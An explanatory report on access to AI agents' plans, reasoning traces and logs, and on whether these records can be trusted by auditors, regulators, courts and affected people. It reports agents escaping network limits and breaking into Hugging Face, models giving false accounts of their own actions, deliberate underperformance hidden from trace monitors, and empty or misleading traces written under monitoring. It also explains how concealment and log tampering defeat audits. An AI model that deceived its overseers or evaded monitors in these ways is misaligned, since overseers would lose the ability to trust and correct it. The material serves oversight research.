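# Access to an AI agent's plans, reasoning traces and logs: what auditors, regulators and affected people should be able to demand

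## What does an AI agent record while it works, and who asks to see it?

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a database or an email account. Most agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. An agent leaves records as it works: plans, passages of reasoning, notes, drafts and logs of the tools it used.

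If an AI agent deletes a customer's files or turns down an application, its plans, reasoning traces and logs may be the only evidence of what it did and why. Auditors, regulators, courts and the people affected all have reasons to ask for these records, but the companies that hold them may want to protect trade secrets and the privacy of other customers. How much outsiders should be able to demand is still debated, and it depends first on which records exist and where they are.

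The record is usually split between the provider, which develops the model, and the deployer, such as a bank or a hospital, which puts the agent to work. Many deployers rent the model over the internet, so some of the record is on the provider's servers and some is on their own.

### The agent loop

In an invented case, a bakery owner who is a sole trader applies to her bank for a €40,000 loan to buy a new oven. The bank's agent for small-business applications works on hers for eleven minutes, then refuses it.

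It got there by going round a loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the same steps fit the bank's agent:

1. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness or scaffolding, takes the instruction ("assess application 48213"). It puts this into a prompt, along with standing rules and a list of available tools.
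2. The model reads the prompt and generates text. This usually includes some reasoning, and it may include a plan (Codex has a special tool for writing one).
3. The model then either requests a tool call, such as a query to a credit bureau, or gives a final answer.
4. If the model requested a tool call, the software makes the call, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model.
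5. The cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools and produces a closing message. Here, that is a refusal letter.

A single task can take hundreds of tool calls. The prompt grows with each one, so by the end it is close to a complete record of the run. But a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When a Codex conversation grows too long, the software replaces the prompt with a shorter version. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* describes a related practice of clearing out old tool results and reasoning that have become irrelevant. Trimming is sensible, but when the model makes a decision, its prompt may lack things it read earlier. The record of the run is complete only if the software saves the prompt before trimming it.

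### The records and who holds them

The model writes the plan, and the deployer's software normally stores it for as long as the deployer chooses. Anthropic has its research agent save the plan to memory at the start, because the system cuts text off once the context passes 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Plans change during a task, so a saved plan may be only the latest version. In a companion report to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) advise developers to log rejected plans as well.

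A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model generates before it answers or acts. Providers of the leading commercial models do not share the unedited trace. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a developer guide that covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, says that no setting returns it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* says the same of GPT-5.5, although customers can see how many tokens the trace used. Whether a trace is what researchers call faithful, meaning that it states the factors that actually produced the answer, is a separate question.

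Both companies can, however, send the customer an encrypted copy of the trace. The customer's software returns it with the next request so the model can continue from its earlier reasoning, but only the provider can decrypt it. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* sets a default of 30 days for deleting inputs and outputs from its API, the interface through which businesses rent the model. A bank that saves everything it receives might keep the encrypted trace for years without being able to read it, and recovering the text would then require both the bank's file and the provider's key.

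By contrast, anyone can download and run open-weight models. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that whoever runs one of the company's gpt-oss models can get the raw trace. So a bank's choice of model partly determines what it can later show anyone.

Customers of the commercial models can read only a summary of the model's reasoning. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. Anthropic's newest models leave the summary field empty by default, and OpenAI includes a summary only on request, so a deployer that keeps the default settings has no readable account of the reasoning. Prompting the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer is not a reliable substitute, since Anthropic warns that several of its models may refuse such requests.

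Scratch work means the notes, memory files, abandoned plans and drafts that the agent writes for its own use. Who holds it depends on where the agent was working. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, files from its memory tool and screenshots from its computer-use tool stay on the customer's systems, and the customer decides how long to keep them. The provider holds any drafts that the agent writes in a container, which is a temporary workspace on the provider's servers. Anthropic keeps container data for up to 30 days, and OpenAI deletes it when the container expires.

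On larger jobs, agents also send each other messages. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's description of a lead agent that splits a query into subtasks and sends each subagent an objective, an output format and guidance on which tools and sources to use. The lead agent's operator is best placed to keep these messages. Bengio and colleagues make that operator responsible for keeping the trail of records coherent, including across organisations.

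The software around the model writes the activity log, a time-stamped record of inputs, tool calls, results and outputs. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that the log should cover each component of this software as well as the model. Their example is a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because the scaffolding did not pass on all the error messages. A log of the model alone would show the mistake without its cause. Even a full log has gaps. If an agent works through a browser, for example, the log may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

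Retention periods for activity logs vary widely. OpenAI stores responses for 30 days by default, but keeps conversations and the data of agents it hosts until the customer deletes them. Anthropic also keeps transcripts from agents it hosts until the customer deletes them. For organisations that use its Compliance API, transcripts of Claude Code sessions on employees' own machines are kept for six years by default.

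Finally, systems that monitor the agent record alerts. Providers scan traffic for misuse with programs called classifiers, and deployers may add their own monitors. OpenAI keeps classifier outputs in its abuse-monitoring logs, normally for up to 30 days. Anthropic keeps flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years and classifier scores for up to seven years. A score can therefore remain for five years after the text it rates has been deleted, so nobody can check the score against it.

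These periods are company defaults, which law or contract can change. Some customers negotiate zero data retention, under which the provider deletes prompts and responses once it has processed a request. The deployer's own logs may then be the only record. Anthropic does not offer zero data retention for the agents it hosts on its own servers, and for Claude Fable 5.2 it requires 30 days' retention unless it expressly authorises an exception.

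### What the loan refusal leaves behind

Suppose the bank runs the agent's software itself and rents the model on standard 30-day terms. It has turned on reasoning summaries and saves whatever the model returns. The baker complains three months after the refusal. The agent's work created nine records, but some no longer exist by then.

| Record | Writer | Sample content | Who has it after three months |
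|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Model | "1. Pull credit file. 2. Check 12 months of cash flow. 3. Compare with lending policy. 4. Decide and write letter." | Bank |
| Raw reasoning trace | Model | "Cash flow covers repayments 1.2 times, policy asks for 1.25. Close. But Mill Street keeps being closed for roadworks, so sales could fall. Decline." | Bank, in encrypted form only |
| Reasoning summary | A second model at the provider | "Compared cash flow with the lending policy and found that it fell short." | Bank |
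| Scratch note | Model | "No accounts for December. Estimated from November." | Bank |
| Abandoned draft | Model | "We are pleased to offer you a smaller loan of €25,000." | Nobody: it went with the provider's temporary workspace |
| Message to a subagent | Model | "Find out about trading conditions on Mill Street. Return three bullet points." | Bank |
| Activity log | Bank's software | "14:02:11, credit bureau query, applicant 48213, result: one late payment" | Bank |
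| Monitor alert | Bank's monitoring system | "Location may have influenced a credit decision. Severity: low. Not reviewed." | Bank |
| Refusal letter | Model | "Your cash flow does not meet our lending criteria." | Bank and baker |

The baker has only one of the nine records, and with it she can argue only about cash flow. If she could read the trace, she might point out that the roadworks ended in March. The scratch note would let her send in the December accounts, which might lift her over the threshold. If the draft had survived, she would have learned from it that a loan of €25,000 had been considered.

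### Who asks, and for what

Besides the baker, an auditor might want this file to test the bank's claims. If the bank advertises that its agent treats all applicants alike, an auditor would need hundreds of loan files to check this, and one baker's late payment would hardly matter. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) adds that auditors need to know where records came from, which version of a policy applied and what the agent had permission to do.

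A regulator enforces rules and can often compel a company to answer. A banking regulator, perhaps prompted by similar complaints about several banks, would want to know whether the bank broke lending law. It might be more interested in the unreviewed alert about location than in anything the model wrote, because the alert is evidence of how the bank supervises its agent.

A court settles a dispute between particular parties. If the baker sued, the court would examine her refusal closely and would have little use for the other files unless they helped explain hers. Each side would also have a motive to attack the other's evidence, so it would matter whether anyone could have altered the log.

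An affected person is anyone an agent makes a decision about or harms, whether or not they used it. One popular proposal is an "action ledger" that lets users check what an agent did on their behalf, but this would be of limited use to the baker because the agent's user is the bank. She wants to understand the refusal and contest it. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that people in her position may need only four things: the action that concerned them, the authority claimed for it, the name of the responsible organisation and a route to correction. This seems too little for the baker, who could not dispute the roadworks without knowing that they had come up.

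Shi and DiFranzo note that a full record can expose sensitive data or proprietary reasoning, while a short summary can leave out the evidence someone needs to challenge an action. They propose giving each audience its own view of the same underlying record. They also stress that a log is only evidence, and that someone must have the power to question the organisation and require a correction. They examined 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers, and found monitoring traces clearly visible in 37 and a way to contest an action in just one. They chose documents rich in technical detail and could not see undisclosed controls, so the figures describe what is public rather than what companies do.

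### Four duties behind the word "access"

People who call for "access" to agent records often don't distinguish between four duties: creating a record, keeping it, letting someone inspect it and handing over a copy. A rule can impose any one of these without the others.

Creating the record comes first, because no one can later obtain one that was never made. If the bank had left reasoning summaries turned off, it would have had none to hand over under a court order. Bengio and colleagues say the companies that build agents should design the logging, while deployers should configure it for their own use and protect the logs from tampering.

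Privacy concerns begin with the duty to keep records, because a stored file can leak even if nobody asks to see it. Ezell and colleagues propose that companies store complete logs for an initial period and keep them longer if an investigation requires it. They would also allow a longer initial period for riskier work, such as helping users with financial decisions.

Inspecting a file and copying it carry different risks. An inspector can read the file on the holder's premises and take away only notes. Ezell and colleagues suggest on-site access for the most sensitive material, including the scaffolding code and the model itself. A copy lets the recipient's own expert test the file at leisure, but it also takes the file out of the holder's control. For that reason, Ezell and colleagues would include only redacted or non-sensitive parts of the logs in incident reports and have companies share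 fuller versions with investigators on request.

The loan file shows that a bank can meet some of these duties without meeting others. The bank created the reasoning trace through its agent and has kept it for three months. It could give the baker a copy tomorrow, but the copy would be encrypted, and neither she nor anyone at the bank could read it.

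## Can an agent's activity logs be trusted as evidence?

The encrypted trace in the baker's file is unreadable, but the bank's activity log is in plain text. The log is a record that the bank's software, not the model, made as each event happened. The refusal letter is a self-report, the model's own account of what it did. In 2026 agents gave false accounts of their own actions, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a large case.

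A log usually contains self-reports, because it stores the model's messages. It may accurately record that the model wrote "all tests passed" even though the tests failed. Shi and DiFranzo warn that the same system may take an action and write the explanation and validation that people use to justify it.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades evidence by the strongest adversary it can withstand. An agent's own account of its actions can't withstand any. If the provider controls the log, the agent can't alter it, but the provider can. Records that an outsider has witnessed are better because they resist later tampering. The best records also resist fabrication at the moment of writing, because they come from a computing environment that can prove which code it ran. The bank controls its own log, so the baker would have to rely on the bank's honesty.

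### What it takes to reconstruct an incident

Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an incident into the way developers built the system, the conditions it was working in, and the agent's own errors in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. To tell these apart, investigators need three kinds of information:

- Activity logs, with the standing instructions, user prompts, outside material such as web pages, reasoning traces, and outputs. Each entry needs a timestamp and identifiers for the session and the model.
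- System documents, including a change log for each model version that covers training data, training methods and the surrounding software. In serious cases investigators may also need access to the system itself.
- Tool information, such as the tool's version, how the agent got its login details, what errors came up, and what state the tool was in before and after (the contents of a shopping cart, for example).

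Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, as their case study. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data without the user doing anything, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. The public accounts don't show whether the model mistook the hidden instructions for the user's or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. These two problems would need different fixes. Ezell and colleagues say that investigators would need the logs, the reasoning traces and the documents on Copilot's defences and the later patch.

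Investigators may also want to rerun the incident. This requires the exact model version and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is. The news site The Decoder reported in August 2026 that METR, which evaluates AI models, wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts or environments, and interview staff.

METR had just tried such a reconstruction for a July 2026 incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their network restrictions and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, but the timestamps were reconstructed and a small fraction of the relevant activity was missing. According to Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the team spent roughly $400,000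 in API credits on its analysis. METR calls the AI agents that did much of the reading "often-unreliable".

None of this is possible if the logs weren't kept, so Ezell and colleagues want longer retention for riskier work. They accept that a full investigation may be impossible under zero data retention, and suggest that providers limit which customers can have it.

### Choices made before anything goes wrong

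By the time the baker complains, the bank has already decided which questions its log can answer.

One choice is how much detail to record. If the entry for the credit check contained only the query, the log would show that the agent looked up her credit history but not that it found a late payment. Official guidance can leave the same gap. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) notes that a draft internet standard for agent identity requires logs to include the action requested but not details such as an email's recipient.

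The bank could also save money by logging only a sample of runs. A random tenth would be enough to estimate the average refusal rate, but it would have a 90% chance of leaving out the baker's application. A sample can also easily miss rare faults. If the agent makes a serious error in five applications out of 5,000, a one-in-ten sample has a 59% chance of missing all five.

Redaction involves a similar trade-off. Removing addresses protects applicants, but it also prevents an auditor from testing whether the agent treats some streets worse than others. Replacing each address with a district code would allow a rougher test.

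The log should also identify the exact model version. If it contains only the product's name and the provider has since updated the model, an investigator who reruns the application may be testing a different model from the one that refused it. The log should identify the version of the bank's lending policy too. Shi and DiFranzo note that a trace can record tool calls without the version of the policy that allowed them.

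Finally, there is the retention period. A 30-day log is no help with a complaint that arrives after three months, however detailed it was.

### Checking the log against another record

Guidance on logging is still being developed. An international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, was in final draft in September 2026. The drafts that Zhao could read do not specify which records would settle a particular claim, so Zhao starts from the claim. "Our agent is safe" is too vague to audit. An auditable claim specifies, before anyone reaches a verdict, the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding.

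An auditor can judge a claim about an agent's actions "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". One proven violation contradicts a claim that every action followed the policy. Supporting that claim is harder, because the auditor needs evidence that the records captured every relevant action and that each one complied. If neither verdict is possible, the auditor reports the claim as undecidable and names the missing record.

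Above all, Zhao wants auditors to check whether the log includes all of the agent's actions by comparing it with a record that the agent does not write. In Zhao's short proof, an agent sends two emails with approval and a third without, and leaves the third out of its log. The log is then identical to that of an agent that sent only the two approved emails. No rule based only on the log can tell these cases apart, so none can safely return "supported".

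Suppose a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For March, the mail server shows 200 external messages from the agent's account, while the agent's log lists 188. If each of the 188 entries matches a message on the server, the log covers 188 ÷ 200, or 94%, of the messages. The auditor has to match individual entries because the totals can hide both missing entries and entries for emails that were never sent. If three of the 188 match nothing on the server, the log covers only 185 messages (92.5%) and also lists three emails that apparently never went out.

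Even with a score of 94%, the twelve missing items could be the ones that matter, and the auditor must first find out who sent them. Zhao constructs a similar case in which a signed log lists three emails but the mail gateway shows four. A person might have used the same account, so the auditor can't tell whether the agent sent the fourth email until another record identifies the sender.

If the agent did send all twelve, the firm cannot claim that it logs every email, but its claim about approvals might still be true. If a separate authorisation server, which the agent cannot alter, holds a person's prior approval for each of the 200 messages, the auditor can support that claim without the agent's log. If the server's records are complete and lack an approval for even one message, the claim fails. A click on "confirm" in the agent's chat window would not replace the missing approval, because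 the only record of the click would come from the agent's side.

The 94% applies only to email that passes through this server. If the agent can also upload files to websites, the firm needs another independent record of those uploads. Zhao's cases are invented for teaching, and the method is untested. The proofs also assume that the agent and the team running it may leave actions out of the log but never make them up, which may not hold for a firm with something to hide.

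### What a hash chain detects

Companies often offer "tamper-proof" logs as a guarantee. The usual technique is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short code, or fingerprint, and changing even one character of the text gives a different fingerprint. For the bank's log, a chain would work like this:

1. The software writes the first entry, "14:02:11, credit bureau query, applicant 48213, result: one late payment", and computes its fingerprint, say 7c1e. (Real fingerprints are much longer.)
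2. It writes the second entry, includes 7c1e in it, and computes the fingerprint of the whole entry, say b09a.
3. It includes b09a in the third entry and carries on in the same way, so the last fingerprint depends on every entry in the log.
4. An auditor later recomputes the fingerprints in order and compares them with the stored ones.

If someone changes "one late payment" to "three late payments", the first entry no longer produces 7c1e, and the check fails. It also fails if someone deletes an entry from the middle or reorders the entries. However, anyone who controls the whole log can edit an entry and recompute every fingerprint after it, or cut entries off the end. Either way, the new chain passes the check. To prevent this, the bank would have to give the latest fingerprint to an outsider at regular intervals. The auditor could then compare the log with a value that the bank cannot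 change.

Some products let customers verify the logs themselves. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes one, an open-source, hash-chained audit trail that the vendor runs but cannot edit.

Even then, a chain protects only what the software wrote. If the first entry was false when written, the chain preserves the falsehood. If the software never logged an event, no broken link shows the omission.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, added a hash chain to the log of a coding agent called aider and made the agent's software write false records. In 14 runs the software left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

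Logs can also be incomplete without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs. For example, when the model requested several tools at once, the software rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection, leaving records that looked complete.

Careful reading often fails to detect altered records. Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each and mixed them with the originals. The best AI reader flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals, while a human panel flagged 37% and 10%. Another AI reader caught 85% of the altered records but also flagged 42% of the originals.

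A second log, kept outside the agent's software, worked much better. It captured all traffic with the model, every process started and every file changed. In a test with rules fixed in advance, comparing the two logs mechanically in both directions found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. None of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

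These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes. Whoever runs a second log could also rewrite it. Dai and colleagues checked for this by retrieving the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls, which matched exactly. A customer with zero data retention could not do this check. The bank may have another check, since the credit bureau probably keeps its own record of the query about the baker.

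### Can occasional audits deter misconduct?

Checking every run this thoroughly would be expensive, so auditors might check a random few and rely on the threat of being caught to deter violations. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) models when this would work. In the model, an agent chooses an authorised or unauthorised action and, if the action is unauthorised, how much to conceal. The provider commits to choosing checks at random, with odds the agent knows, and sets the penalty for detected violations.

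Economists have long argued that inspections can be rare if fines are heavy. A person can pay only so much, but the provider of an AI agent writes the training objective and can make the penalty as large as it likes.

In simplified form, a violation is worthwhile for the agent if

*g* − *c* > *p* × *d* × *S*

where *g* is the gain from the violation, *c* the cost of concealing it, *p* the probability of an audit, *d* the probability that an audit finds the evidence despite the concealment, and *S* the penalty. Say the gain is 10 and the penalty 1,000. With no concealment and certain detection, auditing 1% of runs is enough to cancel the gain. If the agent can spend 2 on concealment and halve the chance of detection, its net gain is 8 and the audit rate has to rise to 1.6%. But if spending 2 erases the evidence completely, *d* is zero. The expected penalty is then zero too, and the agent comes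 out 8 ahead even if the provider audits every run and multiplies the penalty by a million.

Audits deter violations only if the evidence survives, which is a good reason to store logs where the agent has no permission to change or delete them. If the agent can still erase evidence, the provider has to make violations less rewarding or concealment harder.

Gans and Holden add two more conditions for rare audits to deter every type of agent. The agent must be unable to learn before it acts whether it has been selected for audit, and the penalty must be able to exceed the loss of the task's reward. They also find that more auditing leads the agents that still misbehave to conceal more, so auditors may catch a smaller share of them. A drop in detected violations is therefore weak evidence of better behaviour.

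They apply the model to the Hugging Face break-in, where the evidence of the main violation withstood the agents' attempts to alter it, but the other two conditions failed. OpenAI had fixed the scoring method in advance, so the agents could benefit from investigating it. The worst penalty they expected was disqualification. Many had tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, so they would have earned nothing by stopping and had nothing to lose by cheating.

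Gans and Holden's model assumes that a formal penalty changes what the agent does, though they acknowledge that it might not. A separate model in Hochberg's *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) shows a similar problem in training. Penalising detected cheating can restore honest work on tasks the system is confident it can solve, but on harder tasks it can replace open cheating with hidden cheating if concealment is easy enough. Both models support giving an agent some credit for stopping when it cannot do a task by permitted means, as a partial remedy.

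## Does a reasoning trace show why the agent acted?

An activity log can show that the bank's agent refused the baker's loan, but not why. An overseer would look for the reasons in the reasoning trace. Suppose the provider decrypts it, and the baker reads that her cash flow was close to the bank's threshold, that roadworks keep closing Mill Street, and that sales could fall. The next word is "Decline". It looks as though the agent refused the loan because of the roadworks.

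A reasoning trace may not show why the agent acted. A model generates its trace in the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that the trace matches what produced the decision. For example, the trace might cite roadworks when the decision was actually based on a late payment on a person's credit file, or even on their surname.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is how well a trace matches what happened inside the model. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call a step in a trace faithful if the model's internal activity represents the step's content and this representation helps cause the answer.

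Li and colleagues call a behaviour monitorable if a given kind of reader, human or AI, can detect it from the trace in new cases more accurately than a crude rule, such as always giving the most common verdict. The same behaviour may therefore be monitorable for a lending expert but not for the baker.

A trace can be unfaithful and still easy to monitor. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses the fact that 2 × 2 = 4 in a long multiplication without writing it down. The trace omits part of the computation, so it is not fully faithful, but any reader who knows the fact can follow it. Guan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, consider complete faithfulness too strict a requirement and hard or even impossible to measure. They care about faithfulness only as far as it affects monitorability.

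One experiment, however, gives modest evidence that what a model wrote was connected to what it concluded. Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-14B, an open-weight model, look for security flaws in computer code. They then removed a pattern in its internal activity that was associated with the step of identifying a flaw. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed randomly chosen patterns.

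But a jury of three AI models graded the written analyses badly, even though it also had the code and the correct answer. Its grade was exactly right 42% of the time, while grading every analysis "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. In one case, all three models accepted a fluent explanation of a flaw that could not exist. Two people who graded the same analyses agreed with each other far more than the jury agreed with either of them. A regulator who gets access to traces will also need someone competent to read them.

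Training a model to produce shorter reasoning traces can also affect their faithfulness and monitorability differently. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports that in its tests, faithfulness mostly fell while monitorability was mostly preserved.

### The hint experiment

Nobody can look up a model's real reasons and compare them with its trace. Researchers get round this by planting a reason themselves:

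1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer, say C.
2. They ask the same question again with a hint that points to another option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A.
3. If the model switches to A, they infer that the hint changed its answer, because nothing else in the question was different.
4. They read the trace. If the model argues for A on other grounds and never mentions the hint, they count the trace as unfaithful.

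*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early experiment that Turpin and colleagues ran in 2023 on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. Turpin's team gave the models an implicit hint by arranging the options so that the correct choice was always in the same position, such as B. The models then often picked B when it was wrong and wrote detailed justifications that never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

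Those models reasoned in writing because the prompt told them to. Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested models that developers had trained to reason before answering. They did better, but still usually didn't acknowledge the hint. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues also describe a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4, where the model invented arithmetic that gave 4.

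METR replied in August 2025 with *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, which first questioned whether the hint had caused the model to switch its answer. In the version METR examined, the hint gave the right answer to a question that the model had previously got wrong. To see how often a model changes its answer without a hint, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same 198 multiple-choice questions twice. Of the 52 it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. A model that reaches the right answer by luck or a better second attempt hasn't used the hint and has no reason to mention it, so the original experiment may have counted some faithful traces as unfaithful.

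METR's larger objection was that the hints were too easy. A model can use a hint like "the answer is A" without writing anything down. METR therefore wrote 131 clues, some of which took several steps to work out, and attached them to mathematics problems that the models could not solve unaided and whose answers they could not realistically guess. It also relaxed the test, so that a trace passed if the model either mentioned the clue or showed every major step of working it out.

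When a clue was too complex to use without written reasoning, METR found only three plausibly unfaithful traces in 21,272. An AI detector that read the traces, without seeing the clues, caught 99.3% of the runs in which a model had used one and correctly cleared 96.2% of the runs in which no clue was available. It caught about 99% even for the easiest clues, which models often used without acknowledgement. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) also found that models acknowledged complex hints more often than simple ones. They acknowledged a simple leaked answer only 1–3% of the time, but the rate for a hint in the form of an equation often exceeded 80%.

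METR's results come from artificial conditions. METR told the models firmly to use the clues because they otherwise tended to ignore them. Runs with clues also had different prompts from runs without, which may have made detection easier.

More importantly for the baker, METR expects traces to be much less informative about simple behaviour, such as taking protected characteristics into account when reviewing a CV. A model will probably have to do some of its planning in writing to sabotage a computer system, but it can mark down an applicant because of her surname without any planning. Traces may therefore be most useful against elaborate misconduct and least useful against ordinary discrimination, which many people affected by an agent's decisions will want to prove.

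The hint experiment also looks for only one kind of unfaithfulness, rationalisation, in which the model settles on an answer and then writes a justification. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes two others, and no single test catches all three. A model may need to write a long trace to reach its answer even though the words do not reflect the calculation. Researchers test for this by changing or deleting parts of the trace and checking whether the model does worse, as it should if it relies on those parts. A model may also hide information in its choice of words (steganography). If it does, rewording the trace without changing its apparent meaning should make the model perform worse.

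### Measuring monitorability

In December 2025 Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a set of tests that measure monitorability directly, and in April 2026 they released most of the datasets. In each test an agent does a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the agent did. The monitor gets only the trace, only the actions, or everything. A grader supplies the correct answer.

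There are three kinds of test:

- Intervention tests extend the hint experiment. The researchers change something in the agent's environment, and the monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the result.
- Process tests use tasks with few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires particular theorems. The monitor has to identify the steps that the agent took.
- Outcome-property tests use behaviour that the researchers can check independently. In a coding task, for example, they can establish whether the agent cheated, and the monitor has to work this out too.

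The score is called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives its simple form as the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. Suppose an agent cheats in 100 runs and behaves honestly in another 100. If the monitor catches 80 of the cheating runs and clears 95 of the honest ones, it scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A perfect monitor scores 1. A monitor that flags every run catches all the cheating but clears no honest runs, so it scores 0. Flagging runs by coin toss would score about 0.25.

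Intervention tests need more care because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. The researchers collect 30 responses with the change and 30 without. If the change does not make the target answer more common, the monitor has nothing to detect, and they drop the problem. Guan and colleagues later found that some problems had passed this check by chance. They now use 60% of the responses to select problems and the other 40% to calculate the score.

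The correction overturned one of their own findings, that monitorability fell late in a training run. The test measured whether a monitor could spot a model underperforming on purpose. The apparent drop arose because the model had mostly stopped doing so, which left the monitor little to detect. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows that other developers have begun to use the released tests.

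Monitors that could read the trace did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions, and longer traces were generally easier to monitor. But newer models are not necessarily easier to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the decrease came from shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly so. GPT-6 Astra can do much more without written reasoning than its predecessors. When GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote traces of similar length, much of the difference disappeared.

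In a test with health questions, the prompt included a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted GPT-6 Astra's answers over many runs, but in its traces the model gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". If the baker's street had influenced the decision on her application in the same way, the trace might contain a sensible argument about cash flow, and only someone who compared many applications could see the influence.

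Other developers besides OpenAI have reported a decline. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though still legible, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish a standard set of such measurements.

### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate reader of reasoning traces can be wrong about most of the decisions it flags, because misconduct is usually rare. Suppose the bank's agent makes 1,000 loan decisions, and an improper factor, such as the applicant's surname, influences 20 of them. A reader that catches 80% of the improper decisions and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones will flag 16 improper decisions and 49 sound ones.

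| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tainted decisions | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Sound decisions | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 alarms, about one in four, are true. If an auditor reported all 65 as discrimination, most of the accusations would be false. But the reader works well for deciding which files to open, because the auditor can find 16 of the 20 tainted decisions by checking 65 files instead of 1,000.

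Reducing false alarms would help more than raising the catch rate. METR's detector caught nearly everything, but it wrongly flagged 3.8% of innocent runs. At those rates the bank would get about 20 true alarms and 37 false ones. According to OpenAI figures reported by AEI, an American think tank, about 2.1% of responses from GPT-5, a 2025 model, involved deceptive reasoning. OpenAI's monitor caught 84% of those cases, and 81% of its alarms were correct. If all three figures describe the same mix of responses, the monitor wrongly flagged only about 0.4% of the innocent ones.

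False alarms often come from traces that make proper conduct look suspicious. In one of OpenAI's coding tests, the monitor wrongly flagged honest runs by GPT-5.6 Sol because the traces contained suspicious steps, such as temporary hacks that the model later reversed. A lending agent might similarly write that an applicant's surname suggests a certain ethnicity and that it must ignore this. A monitor that searches for mentions of ethnicity would flag the passage, although the agent had done what the law requires.

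### Incriminating traces and clean ones

A flag is still stronger evidence of a tainted decision than a clean trace is of a sound one. In the bank example, a tainted decision is 16 times as likely as a sound one to be flagged (80% against 5%), while a sound decision is only about five times as likely as a tainted one to pass without a flag (95% against 20%).

Another reason to take incriminating passages seriously is that what a model has already written affects what it writes next, so a bad reason in the trace can affect the decision. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes experiments in which inserting reasoning into models' traces reliably changed their answers. The hint experiments show that a bad reason can also affect a decision without appearing in the trace.

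A clean trace is even weaker evidence if the agent can control what it writes. OpenAI instructed two models to answer some questions wrongly on purpose and to avoid detection. A monitor that read only the traces caught nearly 100% of the deliberate errors by GPT-5.6 Sol but fewer than 11% of those by GPT-6 Astra. Suppose the bank's reader caught only 11% of tainted decisions and still wrongly flagged 5% of the rest. If 2% of all decisions were tainted, a decision the reader didn't flag would still have a 1.9% chance of being tainted.

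In another test, OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra not to reason about the question in its trace. The model wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then answered correctly.

Agents in ordinary use are not normally told to hide anything. But in a hacking test, just telling GPT-6 Astra that a monitor was reading its trace made it write much less, and in some successful attacks it left the trace empty. A monitor that could also see the agent's actions caught every one of these attacks, so overseers should ask for the activity log as well as the trace.

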